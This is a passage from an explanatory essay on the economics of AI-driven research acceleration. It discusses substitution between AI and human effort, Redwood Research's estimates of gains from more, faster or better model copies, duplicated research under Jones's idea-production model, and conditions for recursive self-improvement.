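Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a very poor replacement for human effort. If the two matter equally at the start, the model gives

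output = (½ × AI^−3 + ½ × human^−3)^(−1/3)

with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the AI's part raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by a million raises output by 26%, and no amount of AI can do better while human effort stays the same. This is a harsher limit than Amdahl's law gives when half of the task is serial, which would allow a doubling.

Even the number of releases may overstate the gain to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four online stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor or people take time to discover good ones. The GitHub data come mostly from public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

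Adding agents speeds up the stages that already take little time, so their value depends on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. The elasticity was estimated when people still did most of the reviewing, but that was changing within months at the company He and colleagues studied.

### More copies, faster copies or better copies

If better algorithms give a laboratory ten times as much effective compute, it can run more copies of its model, run each copy faster, or make each copy more capable. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates one possible combination of these gains for models that already match the best human researchers. The laboratory would get three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, and each copy's rank in its profession would improve 20-fold. For example, a model as good as the 1,000th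 best software engineer would become as good as the 50th.

A model's rank among people stops working as a measure once the model is better than all of them. The post extends the ranking with a hypothetical best person from several Earths. Its preferred measure is standard deviations of ability within the profession, and a tenfold gain adds about 1.2 of these, with wide error bars.

The estimate of 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams taken by people, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation on contest problems at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3, probably with about ten times the compute each time. A calculation from human brain size gives 3 to 6 standard deviations, and one from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero gives 2 to 4. The brain calculation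 takes a correlation measured over small differences in size and applies it to a tenfold difference, which the human data cannot support. The post gives this calculation little weight, though it does raise the estimate somewhat.

The mixture may also count some of the gain twice. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but it cost about 20 times as much per token when each was released, so the same budget would run far fewer copies. The post assumes a similar gain in quality plus three times as many copies. Better algorithms might deliver both, because they can also make a model cheaper to run, but the comparison with GPT-3.5 isn't evidence that they do.

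The post's guess is that when AI can do all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory could run 20,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth best human AI researcher. Together they would do the work of a million researchers. The factor of 50 combines work without rest (3 times), faster thinking (5 times), better coordination (2 times) and switching between large and small models (2 times), which multiply to 60 and are rounded down. The post's median guess is that six tenfold gains would follow within a year, giving about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations above the best people.

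The post gives two reasons not to spend everything on quality. Some work benefits more from many copies of a model than from a better model, and a laboratory in a hurry needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models. The author calls the whole exercise speculative.

As with processors, extra speed is worth more than an equal increase in copies, because some chains of thought can't be divided.

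### Duplicated research

Economists who study innovation usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 experiments look promising and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers then try about 63 different experiments, and 200 try about 87, or 37% more. They could avoid the overlap by coordinating, but that takes time and messages. Copies of one model may overlap even more than people do, since a model's repeated answers to a problem tend to follow the same few lines of reasoning.

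The usual formula comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published his model in 1995:

rate of discovery = constant × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. An exponent λ below 1 on L accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is one half, 50 times as many researchers make discoveries about 7 times as fast. If every researcher and every experiment in a laboratory instead ran 50 times as fast, the laboratory would make discoveries 50 times as fast, with no extra duplication. If only the researchers were faster, they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

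People who expect a lot from very large teams can argue that AI research is a big enough job to support them. Communication may also become more efficient. Agents now write messages to one another in ordinary language, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day share their internal numbers directly. There is also some evidence from practice, since Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems is already speeding up its work, though this is again the company's own account.

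A better single model can make a team unnecessary. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of teams shrank as models improved, and the newest models often beat teams on their own. More agents also don't shorten an experiment that takes a month, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips must split them between running agents and running the experiments the agents propose.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, applies Jones's model to AI. It defines A as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a 1% rise in A raises the rate of discovery by more than 1% while outside inputs such as human researchers stay fixed, the growth rate of A keeps rising on its own. According to the paper, studies of past progress in software and AI suggest that this condition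 is not met without additional feedback. AI systems that do research could supply that feedback, because better algorithms would give a laboratory more and better AI researchers.

The amount of feedback needed depends heavily on how much the copies duplicate each other's work. Suppose, for illustration, that φ is one half, and that each tenfold gain in A brings Redwood Research's three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. The condition then requires the rate of discovery to rise more than tenfold. The larger stock of ideas multiplies the rate by 3.2, and the extra speed multiplies it by 1.25. If copies count in full, they multiply it by 3, for a total of 11.9, and progress accelerates even if the copies are no more capable than before. If λ is one half, the copies multiply it by only 1.7, for a total of 6.8, so better copies would have to make research about 1.5 times as productive.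 That seems modest for a gain of more than one standard deviation, but nobody has measured the effect, and fixed experiment times or scarce chips would raise the requirement.

Two of the same researchers say in a METR research note (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models become more capable. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments, and the compute for training and running models, but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though they describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft.
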